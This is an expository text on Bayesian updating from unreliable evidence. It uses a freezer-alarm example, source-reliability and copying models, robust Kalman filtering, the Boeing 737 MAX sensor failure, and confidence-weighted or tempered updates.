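If only one coin was seen, the reported heads is equally likely to be Al's or Betty's. In either case, the other coin has a 1/2 probability of being heads, so the overall probability that both are heads is 1/2.

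Yablo works with coins, dice and diagnoses, but the same idea applies to the alarm. The agent is certain that the alarm sounded. It also notices that the tone was flat and unbroken, which a rigid update on "the alarm sounded" would ignore. The tone makes the agent 60% sure that a jammed switch produced the sound. If the probability of failure stays at 0.10 given a jammed switch and rises to 4/13 given a properly working alarm, the agent's credence in failure becomes 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 4/13 = 0.18.

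A defender of strict conditionalization would add the tone to the evidence and condition on everything. Yablo says there is nothing definitively wrong with this, but he doubts that anyone could state the required propositions, which would be bafflingly complex, or know in advance how probable they make each hypothesis. His objection is stronger for a person glimpsing a coin than for an alarm that records its own signal, because an engineer can count how often jammed switches produce an unbroken tone. His own rule also requires the 60% as an input, and he accepts that no algorithm will supply it.

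The same dispute arises over the wording of reports. In an example that Yablo takes from Stephan Krämer, a doctor tells you that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", but if your credence in a break was 0.50, the doctor's words should raise it, perhaps to 0.75, because they suggest that she may have seen signs of a break. An agent that conditions on the doctor's choice of those words can get this result too. Yablo grants that this is possible but considers it a step backward, a return to conditioning on appearances.

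### Putting the source into the model

In the cold store example, the agent can also assign credences to the alarm's condition. Suppose the alarm has a 0.10 probability of being stuck on, whatever the state of the freezer, and otherwise sounds with probability 0.80 if the freezer has failed and 0.20 if it has not. The agent then conditions on the alarm having sounded.

| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of sounding | Product | Credence after |
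|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm stuck, freezer failed | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Alarm stuck, freezer working | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.269 |
| Alarm in order, freezer failed | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.072 | 0.216 |
| Alarm in order, freezer working | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.162 | 0.485 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.334 | 1 |

The last column is each product divided by 0.334. The rest follows from the products:

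- Credence in failure: (0.010 + 0.072) / 0.334 = 0.25.
- Credence that the alarm is stuck: (0.010 + 0.090) / 0.334 = 0.30.
- Credence in failure if the agent then learns that the alarm is stuck: 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.090) = 0.10.
- Credence in failure if it learns that the alarm is in order: 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.162) = 0.31.

The credence that the stock is spoiled is 0.21 after the alarm sounds. It falls to 0.115 if the alarm turns out to be stuck and rises to 0.25 if it turns out to be working.

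Undermining now works because "the freezer has failed" and "the alarm is stuck" were independent before the alarm sounded and no longer are. Given that the alarm sounded, the probability that it is stuck is 0.12 if the freezer has failed and 0.36 if the freezer is working. Strict conditionalization can create this dependence because it is rigid only with respect to "the alarm sounded".

The order of events no longer matters either. If the agent first learns that the alarm is stuck, the alarm is certain to sound whether or not the freezer has failed, so the sound has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the credence in failure stays at 0.10. At this level, the agent's updating therefore satisfies both commutativity and holism.

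An agent may never have considered that the alarm could stick. It can add this possibility later and redo the table if it has kept its original credences and a record that the alarm sounded. The figure of 0.80 alone is not enough to redo the calculation.

### The most that one report can show

The chance that a source is faulty limits how strong the evidence from a single report can be, however accurate the source is when it works. Suppose engineers improve the alarm until it makes no mistakes unless it is stuck. The alarm then always sounds if the freezer has failed, but it also sounds with probability 0.10 if the freezer is working, because it might be stuck. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.10 = 10, so the credence in failure can't rise above 10/19, or about 0.53. To raise it further, the agent needs an alarm that is less likely to stick, or a second source.

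Listening to the same alarm for longer is a poor substitute. Suppose it checks the freezer every hour, the freezer's state doesn't change, and the alarm's errors are independent from hour to hour when the alarm is working properly.

| Consecutive hours in which the alarm sounds | Credence in failure | Credence that the alarm is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
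| 5 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The credence in failure rises at first and then falls back toward 0.10, because a working alarm would have missed an hour by then. In 1980 Daniel Garber objected that, under Field's version of Jeffrey's rule, repeated exposure to one stimulus would drive a credence toward 1. An agent that models the source avoids this. One sounding from each of two alarms that might stick independently is much more informative than two soundings from the same alarm. Each alarm's sounding has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 / 0.28, about 2.9, and together they raise the credence in failure to 0.49.

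### Models of reliability

Philosophers have built general models of this kind for witnesses and other informants. In their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann suppose that a source is either reliable, in which case it reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it asserts the claim with some fixed probability *a* whether or not the claim is true. If *h* is the prior credence in the claim and *r* the credence that the source is reliable, then after the source asserts the claim

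credence in the claim = h × (r + a(1 − r)) / (h × r + a(1 − r))

credence that the source is reliable = h × r / (h × r + a(1 − r))

The likelihood ratio of the report is 1 + r / (a(1 − r)). For an alarm that errs only when stuck, *a* is 1 and *r* is 0.90, so the formula again gives the limit of 10.

Suppose the agent finds a web page stating that its model of freezer has a defective compressor. Its prior credence in the defect, *h*, is 0.10. It is 50% sure that the page is reliable, and it sets *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would make this claim, at 0.20. After reading the page, its credence in the defect rises to 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40, while its trust in the page falls from 0.50 to 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33. In this model, trust rises only if *h* is greater than *a*. If a second, independent page of the same quality also reports the defect, the agent's credence in the defect rises to 0.80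 and its trust in the first page rises to 0.67.

People often judge strangers this way, trusting them less when they say something surprising and more when somebody else confirms what they said. The danger is that an agent with a mistaken prior will trust an honest source less for contradicting that prior. If the agent had started with a credence of 0.50 in the defect, the same page would have raised its trust in the source to 0.71.

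Erik Olsson's model (2011) lets the agent spread its credence over many possible values of the chance that a source tells the truth, including values below one half, where the source is wrong more often than right. For a single report, only the average matters. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that a source tells the truth 90% of the time and 30% sure that it does so only 30% of the time. The average is 0.72, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6, and raises the credence in the defect from 0.10 to 0.22. The credence that the source tells the truth 90% of the time drops from 0.70 to 0.39. If the average falls below one half, a report makes its own claim less probable, which cannot happen with the unreliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

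*Formal Models of Source Reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares the two models conceptually and in simulations. The models behave more alike than their assumptions suggest, though they differ in some ways. The paper concludes that important questions about how an agent should treat testimony remain open.

### Copied reports

The agent's credence of 0.80 after two web pages depends on the pages being independent. If the second page copied the first, its text would be the same whether or not the compressor is defective. Given the first page, the second then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the credence in the defect stays at 0.40. Ten copies would also leave it at 0.40, but an agent that counted them as ten independent pages would be practically certain of the defect.

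More often the agent doesn't know whether the second page is a copy. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.50 to that. If the compressor is defective, the second page reports the defect with probability 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80. If the compressor is fine, the probability is 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, and the credence in the defect rises to 0.49.

| The second page is | Credence in the defect after both pages |
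|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 0.80 |
| A copy with probability 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Certainly a copy | 0.40 |

The agreement between the pages is evidence of copying. A copy is sure to agree, while an independent page had a 0.30 chance of reporting the defect, so the credence that the second page is a copy rises from 0.50 to 0.77. Shared misprints would raise it further.

A copy can still add evidence if the person who made it checked the claim first. If she repeats true claims 90% of the time and false ones 50% of the time, her copy has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If the agent learns that the author of the first page invented the defect, it should stop counting every page that merely repeated the claim as evidence. It can do this only if it recorded where each page got its text.

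### Where the method breaks

All these calculations need numbers that often nobody has measured. For the stuck alarm, a wrong guess has a limited effect. If the agent had put the chance of sticking at 0.01, its credence in failure would have ended at 0.30, and if it had put the chance at 0.50, its credence would have ended at 0.14. No value can take it outside the range from 0.10 to 0.31. A wrong guess matters much more for the web page. If *a* is 0.02 instead of 0.20, the first page alone takes the credence in the defect to 0.85 instead of 0.40, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out how often unreliable pages make this claim. The model also assumes that a source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true, which would be false if a rival manufacturer invented defects only for sound compressors.

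The agent may also doubt its own log, in which case it can treat the log entry as one more report. If the log records every real alarm but also shows one on 2% of the nights when none sounded, reading the entry gives the agent a credence in failure of 0.24 instead of 0.25. But the agent is now certain that it read the entry, which it could also doubt.

Gallow describes the same retreat. Conditioning on "the cube appears red" gives Sabeen the right answers about the trick light, 0.95 and then 0.50. But suppose she learns that a drug has made her a poor judge of how things appear to her. If she had treated the drug and the appearance as independent, her certainty about the appearance would be as hard to undermine as the freezer agent's 0.80 was. She could retreat to "it appears to appear red", but a holist would find a defeater for that too. Gallow says that "this game could go on forever".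 He claims only that a defender of strict conditionalization can't win by retreating another level, not that every level really is open to doubt.

Sources that vouch for other sources produce a similar regress. Suppose a status light on the alarm shows "OK" with probability 0.95 if the alarm is in order and 0.50 if it is stuck. Seeing "OK" lowers the credence that the alarm is stuck from 0.30 to 0.18 and raises the credence in failure from 0.25 to 0.27. The agent might then ask who tested the light, and who checked the tester. The regress is fairly harmless in this case. If the further sources are relevant to the freezer only through the alarm's condition, the credence in failure is always a weighted average of 0.10 and 0.31, so it stays within that range however many sources are added. The agent can stop asking when another answer wouldn't change what it does.

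A check on a source can also share a fault with that source. If one controller runs both the alarm and the light, the light may show "OK" just as often when the alarm is jammed as when it works. The light then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent is back at 0.25.

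## Sensor readings that are rejected, accepted or weighted

The freezer alarm has only two states, but a temperature probe in the same freezer produces a number that can be wrong by a little or a lot. The agent therefore needs a rule for how far each reading should move its temperature estimate. The best-known rule is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to navigate aircraft, ships and spacecraft.

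### The Kalman filter for one temperature

The filter keeps an estimate of the temperature and a variance, which is the average squared error it expects the estimate to have. It repeats two steps. In the first, it predicts the current temperature from its last estimate and raises the variance a little, because the temperature may have drifted. In the second, it moves the prediction part of the way toward a new reading:

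gain = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of sensor)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × variance of prediction

Suppose the filter predicts −18 °C with a variance of 1, and a probe with a variance of 4 reads −10 °C. The gain is 1/5, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way toward the reading, to −16.4 °C. An agent that took the reading as fact would put the temperature at −10 °C. If the probe had been as precise as the prediction, the estimate would have moved halfway, to −14 °C.

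This is Bayes' theorem applied to bell curves (normal distributions). The prediction is the prior, and the reading is virtual evidence. If both variances are right and the errors follow bell curves, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error.

The new variance is 0.8 whatever the probe reads, so even a reading of 40 °C would reduce the filter's uncertainty. Under a bell curve with the combined variance of 5, a reading would differ from the prediction by 8 degrees or more only about once in 3,000 readings. A broken probe is a better explanation, but the filter's model doesn't include that possibility. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) traces the problem to the bell curve's light tails, which give very little probability to large errors. The filter moves its estimate too far, so that the remaining error is small enough to fit the curve.

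### The gate

The simplest protection is a gate, which tests each reading before the filter uses it. The test divides the squared surprise by the combined variance, which here gives 8² / 5 = 12.8. The limit is 6.63, because 99% of sound readings of a single quantity give a result below that. The filter therefore discards this reading and keeps its estimate of −18 °C.

With these variances, the gate admits readings between about −23.8 and −12.2 °C. When a sensor measures several quantities, *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) applies the same test with a matrix of variances. The gate becomes an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the limit comes from a chi-square table with one degree of freedom for each quantity. *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) points out that the gate's size reflects the quality of the estimate,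 since a less certain prediction produces a wider gate.

A gate treats nearly identical readings very differently. A reading of −12.3 °C passes and moves the estimate to about −16.9, while a reading of −12.2 °C fails and leaves it at −18. The gate also rejects one sound reading in a hundred by design.

### Allowing for a faulty reading

The agent can instead give the filter a model of faulty readings. For example, the agent might assume that 5% of readings are faulty and that a faulty reading is equally likely to fall anywhere from −48 to 12 °C. This is called a mixture model because it combines one distribution for sound readings with another for faulty ones.

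The probability density at −10 °C is about 0.00030 per degree for a sound reading and 1/60, or about 0.017, for a faulty one. Weighting these by 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.00028 and 0.00083, so the probability that the reading is sound is 0.00028 / (0.00028 + 0.00083), or about 0.25. The estimate should be −16.4 °C if the reading is sound and −18 °C if it is faulty. Weighting these estimates by 0.25 and 0.75 gives about −17.6 °C.

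| Reading (°C) | Kalman estimate | Estimate with gate | Estimate with mixture | Probability that the reading is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | −17.2 | −17.2 | −17.2 | 0.98 |
| −12 | −16.8 | −18.0 | −17.0 | 0.85 |
| −10 | −16.4 | −18.0 | −17.6 | 0.25 |
| −8 | −16.0 | −18.0 | −18.0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −13.4 | −18.0 | −18.0 | below 0.01 |

Under the mixture, a reading of −12 °C moves the estimate further than a reading of −10 °C does, because beyond a certain point, a more extreme reading is stronger evidence of a broken probe than of a warm freezer.

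The variance also changes more sensibly. After the reading of −10 °C, it rises from 1 to about 1.43 because the agent is now unsure whether the reading was sound. A strange reading cannot raise the variance in either the plain filter or the gated one.

If the 5% and the 60 degrees are correct, we can calculate each method's average squared error after a single reading. Ignoring the probe gives 1.00, the variance of the prediction. Taking every reading as fact gives 18.9. The plain Kalman filter gives 1.41, which is worse than ignoring the probe, because its rare large errors outweigh its many small improvements. The gate gives 0.83 and the mixture 0.82. So for isolated faults, most of the benefit comes from rejecting the most extreme readings, and a crude gate does that almost as well as the full calculation.

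These figures depend on the fault model. If only 1% of readings were faulty, the reading of −10 °C would be sound with probability 0.64, and the estimate would move to −17.0 °C. If 5% were faulty but this type of probe usually failed by showing something within 3 degrees of −10 °C, the probability that the reading was sound would drop to 0.03. An engineer could measure how these probes fail by testing many returned ones, but without such data the fault model's numbers are guesses.

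### Several readings and one target

A radar scan often picks up several echoes at once. One may come from the aircraft being tracked, along with unwanted echoes, called clutter, from birds or rain, and the echoes are not labeled. Probabilistic data association, a method linked to the engineer Yaakov Bar-Shalom, extends the calculation we have just done to handle this.

The filter first draws a gate around the predicted position. According to *The Pointillist Family of Multitarget Tracking Filters* (2015), engineers typically choose a gate that would contain the target's own echo with a probability close to 1. The filter then calculates the probability that each echo inside the gate came from the target, and the probability that none of them did. It averages the differences between the echoes and the predicted position, weighted by these probabilities, and moves its estimate by the gain times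 that average.

The same thing could happen in the cold store if the probe sent its readings by radio and the receiver also picked up stray readings from other equipment. Suppose there is on average one stray reading per 60 degrees, and the probe's own reading gets through 90% of the time. Readings of −17 and −13 °C arrive together. The weight of each is the height of the bell curve at that reading, which is 0.161 for −17 and 0.015 for −13. The weight for "neither" is

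(1/60) × (1 − 0.90 × 0.99) / 0.90 = 0.002

where 0.99 is the chance that a genuine reading passes the gate. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01. The estimate moves to −18 + 0.2 × (0.91 × 1 + 0.08 × 5), or about −17.7 °C.

A simpler method, the nearest-neighbour filter, would treat the reading closest to the prediction as certainly genuine and ignore the other. It would give −17.8 °C. The difference is small here, but it grows when two readings are about equally close to the prediction.

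Probabilistic data association is itself an approximation. If each reading may be sound or faulty, there are two possible histories after one reading, four after two, and more than a million after twenty. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) notes that the computation needed for the exact Bayesian solution grows combinatorially, so engineers use methods that need less of it. Probabilistic data association merges the possibilities after every scan into a single bell curve with the same mean and variance, which discards some information. If the temperature is probably near either −18 or −10 °C, the merged curve may be centred on −14 °C, even though the temperature is almost certainly not near that value.

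### Heavy-tailed errors

Another option is to assume that errors follow a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve, usually Student's t, instead of sorting readings into sound and faulty. We can think of Student's t as a bell curve whose variance is uncertain, so a surprising reading is partly evidence that this reading was unusually noisy.

One way to use it is to alternate between estimating the temperature and estimating how noisy the reading was. With three degrees of freedom, which makes the tails quite heavy, the variance for the current reading is

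(3 × usual variance + expected squared error of this reading) / 4

The agent starts from the Kalman estimate of −16.4 °C, where the expected squared error of the reading is about 42. The formula gives a variance of 13.4, which lowers the gain and moves the estimate back to about −17.4 °C. The expected squared error is larger there, so the variance rises again. After a few rounds the variance settles at about 17.6 and the estimate at −17.6 °C. The reading then has the same influence as if its likelihood had been raised to the power of 0.23, which is an example of tempering.

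The mixture gave the same estimate, −17.6, by coincidence. For a reading of 5 °C, the mixture leaves the estimate at −18.0, while the t distribution moves it slightly, to about −17.8. With the t distribution, the agent doesn't have to specify a range for faulty readings, but it does have to choose how heavy the tails are.

*Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers* (Straka and Hanebeck, 2026) uses a procedure of this kind to track an object from its range and bearing. The filter applies the t distribution only to the parts of a measurement prone to outliers, which in the paper's test means the bearing. In principle, the filter can then discount a bad bearing without also discounting the range measured with it.

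*A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* finds that outliers distort the estimated path much less with a robust filter than with the standard one. But it defines an outlier as a reading with much larger random noise that averages zero, which is close to what such a filter assumes. The outliers in Straka and Hanebeck's test are likewise heavy-tailed noise. Tests like these show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it handles a sensor that is wrong by the same amount every time.

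### When the freezer really has warmed up

All the robust methods discount surprising readings, including those caused by a real change. Suppose the freezer warms suddenly to −10 °C and stays there and, for simplicity, the probe reads exactly −10 °C every hour. The filter adds 0.2 to its variance between readings to allow for drift, which is just enough to keep the plain filter's gain at 0.2.

| Readings of −10 °C so far | Kalman estimate | Estimate with gate | Estimate with mixture |
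|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16.4 | −18.0 | −17.6 |
| 2 | −15.1 | −18.0 | −16.4 |
| 3 | −14.1 | −18.0 | −14.1 |
| 5 | −12.6 | −18.0 | −11.7 |

The gated filter rejects 24 readings in a row. Its variance rises by 0.2 with each rejection, which widens the gate until the filter accepts the 25th reading. By then the freezer has been warm for a day. If the designer had assumed that the temperature never drifts, the gate would never have widened, and the filter would have kept rejecting correct readings forever.

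The mixture does much better. It hardly moves at first, but its growing uncertainty raises the gain, so by the fifth reading it is closer to the truth than the plain filter. (The table merges the possibilities after each reading, as probabilistic data association does.)

A probe stuck at −10 °C in a freezer that was still cold would produce the same readings. The gate would then be right for a day, and the other two filters would be badly wrong within a few hours. The mixture fails because it assumes that each reading has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, which makes three identical faults in a row look almost impossible, although real faults often persist. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* describes the same conflict in radar, where a filter that uses large prediction errors to detect a sudden turn may react to nearby clutter instead.

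A better model could let faults persist. *Probabilistic Data Association-Feedback Particle Filter for Multiple Target Tracking Applications* (2014) represents the source of the readings as a Markov process, in which the current state depends on the previous one. If faults were modeled the same way, a probe that was faulty an hour ago would probably still be faulty now. But a stuck probe and a sudden warming produce the same readings, so the agent would still have to weigh the two explanations by how common each is.

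A second probe helps much more, because the test can then compare the probes with each other instead of with a prediction. The difference between the readings of two working probes, each with a variance of 4, has a variance of 8. If one reads −10 °C and the other −18 °C, the test gives 64 / 8 = 8, which exceeds 6.63, so at least one of them is probably faulty. If the freezer has really warmed, even suddenly, both will read close to −10 °C and pass.

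### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. A flight control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) used only one of them at a time. If the angle of attack becomes too large, the wings stall. The aircraft's engines are larger and further forward than its predecessor's, and near a stall they made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing therefore added MCAS, which responded to a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

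The aircraft has two flight control computers, and MCAS ran on whichever was in charge of the flight, using the sensor on that computer's side. The final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, describes the crash of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. The left computer was in charge because it was the first flight of the day. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, which read about 21° higher than the right one. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Whenever they countered it with the trim switches on their control columns, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again because the reading was still high.

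MCAS treated the angle reading as fact. The aircraft checked its sensors only for electrical faults, such as a broken circuit. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains in its review of the aircraft that a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor could still produce data that the system labelled "valid". MCAS used the angle as though this label confirmed it, when the label meant only that the circuit was working.

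A more cautious filter on the left sensor alone would probably have helped only briefly. The error was large but steady, like the stuck probe's, so a filter that follows lasting changes would soon have accepted it. The aircraft had other evidence against the reading. The right sensor gave a different reading, and KNKT notes that the instruments showed a fairly level aircraft at a relatively high speed, which contradicted the stall warning that the left sensor had triggered.

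Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category that allows a failure probability of up to 1 in 100,000. KNKT argues that it should have been "hazardous", which requires less than 1 in 10 million and generally means using two sensors. KNKT estimates one sensor failure per million flight hours on the 737 MAX, but this is based on one failure in a young fleet. Boeing's longer record for the 737, also in KNKT's report, lists 25 stall-warning activations, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million.

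Even at the lower rate, a high reading isn't trustworthy, because airliners rarely fly close to a stall. If real near-stalls were as rare as sensor faults of this kind, about half of all high readings would be false. Trusting a high reading because sensors seldom fail would repeat the prosecutor's fallacy.

The pilots should at least have seen a warning that the sensors disagreed. Boeing intended this alert to appear on every 737 MAX when the two values differed by 10° or more for ten seconds. By mistake, the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the switches that stopped the stabilizer. KNKT concludes that the missing alert also made it harder for engineers to find the faulty sensor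 before the next flight.

In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed with 157 people on board, and regulators grounded the model. The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the two sensors' readings and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for the sensors' mechanical tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

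If the two sensors' readings are within 5.5° of each other, the computer takes the middle value of those readings and its own previous result. For example, if the left sensor flickers between 2° and 6° while the right one stays at 4° and the previous result was 4°, the result remains 4°. This removes small oscillations, but the previous result is not an independent measurement, so it cannot be used to tell which sensor is right.

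A difference of 21° between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault, so the redesigned system switches MCAS off instead of choosing a reading. This is safe only if the aircraft can fly acceptably without MCAS, and the FAA judged that it could. An agent controlling the freezer's compressor couldn't do the same, because stopping the compressor would spoil the stock.

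The comparison would also miss an error that affected both sensors equally. Boeing therefore limited the harm a false reading could do. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can move the stabilizer by at most 2.5°. The pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

These limits matter because MCAS can still run on one sensor. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one of the two sensors, MCAS continues with the other and has no second reading to compare it with. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

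## Weakening an update by a stated degree of confidence

A Kalman filter weights each reading by variances that an engineer can measure, but an agent often lacks such measurements. Suppose the alarm in the cold store is new, and the agent's only error rates are the manual's 0.80 and 0.20. The program that passes on the alarm attaches a confidence score of 0.5, and nobody has recorded how often reports with that score are right. The agent has reason to update less than it would on the manual's figures alone, but it must decide how much less.

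One method, mixing, averages each likelihood with a neutral value of 1, the likelihood of a report that would arrive whatever the state of the freezer. With confidence *c*,

new likelihood = c × old likelihood + (1 − c) × 1

At a confidence of 0.5, the likelihoods of 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.90 and 0.60. Their ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the credence in failure rises only from 0.10 to 0.14.

Tempering raises each likelihood to a power instead:

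new likelihood = (old likelihood)^c

A power of 0.5 is a square root, so the ratio of 4 becomes 2 and the credence in failure rises to 0.18. The credence in spoiled stock is 0.14 under mixing and 0.17 under tempering, compared with 0.25 for an agent that trusts the manual.

Both methods leave the prior unchanged at a confidence of 0 and give the ordinary Bayesian update at 1. In between, mixing averages the likelihoods, while tempering shrinks the logarithm of their ratio. The two methods' results can differ greatly, as the table shows for four alarms at a confidence of 0.5.

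| Probability of sounding if the freezer has failed / is working | Credence in failure, full update | Mixing | Tempering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 / 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |

### How the report might be wrong

Mixing is correct if there is a probability of 1 − *c* that the report is worthless. At a confidence of 0.5, mixing gives the same result as the earlier model of an alarm that might be stuck on, with the chance of sticking raised from 0.10 to 0.50. One report can then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / (1 − *c*), which is 2 here.

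Tempering suits evidence that the agent would otherwise count too often. If two alarms share a probe and always sound together, an agent that treats them as independent multiplies the odds of a failure by 16. A power of 0.5 reduces this to 4, the right ratio for one alarm. But tempering is little protection against a source that sometimes fails completely. If the false-alarm rate given in the manual is zero, it stays zero when raised to any positive power, so an alarm still leaves the agent certain of a failure at any confidence above zero.

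The first two alarms in the table are equally strong evidence, but mixing weakens the second more. This makes sense if the likely fault is a stuck alarm, since an alarm that rarely sounds when working is more likely to be stuck when it does sound. It makes less sense for other faults. If a faulty alarm sounded on only 20% of nights, the neutral value should be 0.20 instead of 1, and the first alarm would raise the credence in failure to 0.22.

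With mixing, the agent must also decide what counts as one report. Suppose two alarms of the first type sound, with errors that the manual describes as independent. Mixing each one separately gives a credence in failure of 0.20, which is right if each has its own 50% chance of being worthless. Mixing once for the pair gives 0.15, which is right if a single fault would make both worthless. Tempering gives 0.31 whether it is applied to each alarm separately or once to the pair.

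### Confidence as a scale

Richardson's *Learning with Confidence* (2025) develops a general theory of such updates. He defines confidence as how much an agent trusts an observation when it updates. An agent with no confidence in an observation ignores it, while one with full confidence incorporates it completely and irreversibly.

Confidence in this sense differs from the probability that the report is true. An agent that is already nearly sure the freezer has failed may hear the same claim from a source it distrusts. It has little confidence in that report, but its credence in failure stays high. Confidence also differs from the reliability of the source, which a likelihood describes. In the Kalman filter, the gain of 0.2 is the agent's confidence in a reading, the prediction's variance of 1 is the agent's own uncertainty, and the probe's variance of 4 measures reliability. Richardson thinks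 reliability should inform confidence where data exist, but that confidence has a meaning without them.

His example is a company that trains a program to screen job applications and wants to discriminate less than it used to. The company should have low confidence in its past hiring decisions as training data, even if its records of them are perfectly accurate. One could reply that this is still a question of reliability, because an accurate record of whom the company hired may be poor evidence of whom it should have hired.

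Richardson's main axioms describe how beliefs should change with confidence:

- With no confidence, beliefs stay the same.
- Repeating a full-confidence update has no further effect.
- Beliefs change smoothly as confidence increases.
- An agent can make a high-confidence update by first making a lower-confidence one and then moving further.
- If two levels of confidence lead to the same beliefs, every level between them does too.
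- Two independent observations of the same thing have the same effect as one observation with their combined confidence.

Further axioms require that more confidence never produces less belief in the observation, that full confidence produces full belief in it, and that an agent that already fully believes it leaves its beliefs unchanged.

On a scale from 0 to 1, two updates on the same observation with confidences *s* and *t* are equivalent to one with confidence *s* + *t* − *st*, so two at 0.5 are equivalent to one at 0.75. In Richardson's simplest example, the agent averages its old credences with the ones it would have after conditioning, weighted by confidence. Suppose conditioning on "the alarm sounded" would raise the credence in failure from 0.10 to 0.31. An update at 0.5 raises it about halfway, to 0.20. A second raises it to 0.26, and further ones bring it closer to 0.31.

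Richardson's next example uses Dempster's rule, from Dempster-Shafer theory. Applied to ordinary probabilities at a confidence of 0.5, it gives 0.14, while mixing gives 0.20. An agent using Dempster's rule would need a confidence of 0.79 to reach 0.20. Richardson notes that the two rules can reach the same set of beliefs but disagree at every confidence strictly between 0 and 1. So an agent can't tell how far to move from a program's report of "confidence 0.5" unless both use the same rule.

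On this account, Jeffrey's rule is a full-confidence update even when its input is a probability such as 0.80, because the input replaces the agent's old credence. The agent is uncertain about the freezer but fully confident in the figure of 0.80.

Tempering also satisfies the axioms, on a scale that runs from zero to infinity. A power of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian credence of 0.31, and a power of 2 gives 0.64. As the power grows without limit, the agent approaches certainty that the freezer has failed. The Bayesian answer therefore lies between ignoring the alarm and taking its content as fact. If the agent later learns that the source was faulty, it can undo any update with a finite power by dividing its odds by the factor that the update multiplied them by, provided it recorded that factor.

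Richardson leaves open how an agent should set its confidence in an observation. Statisticians have worked on a version of this problem for tempering.

### Choosing the power

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, start from the difficulty of writing down a true model of how data arise. In place of a likelihood, they use a loss function, which measures how badly each hypothesis fits the data. The update is

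new credence ∝ e^(−w × loss) × old credence

where *w* is a weight and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to sum to 1. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, this is tempering with power *w*.

Their main argument for this form is that an agent should reach the same beliefs whether it processes two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. Combined with a few weaker conditions, such as that a hypothesis with a larger loss should end up less probable, this requirement leaves only the exponential form. Tempering meets the requirement, and in the example of the two alarms it gave 0.31 either way. Mixing does not meet it unless the agent decides in advance what counts as one report.

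The framework also covers remarks for which nobody has a probability model. Bissiri and colleagues give the example of an expert who says that a quantity is close to zero. In the cold store, an engineer might say that the temperature is "close to −10 °C", and the agent could use the squared distance from −10 as the loss. The weight on that loss sets how noisy the agent assumes the remark to be. A weight of 1/8 gives the remark the same effect as a reading of −10 °C from a probe with a variance of 4, and moves the estimate from −18 to −16.4 °C.

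Bissiri and colleagues describe several ways to set the weight without recommending one. When the loss comes from a likelihood, they treat the weight as fixed at 1. Their argument shows that tempered updates are coherent but gives no reason to prefer a power of 0.5 to 1. That reason has to come from evidence that the likelihood is wrong.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that an agent is not generally justified in giving the power a prior and estimating it, along with everything else, from the same data it uses to update. A simple version of this fails for the alarm because raising a probability to a smaller power makes it larger. The likelihoods are therefore highest at a power of 0, and the agent would conclude that it should ignore every alarm. Lee and colleagues estimate the power from held-out data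 instead. The best power also depends on the goal, so they use different criteria for estimating a hidden quantity and for predicting new observations.

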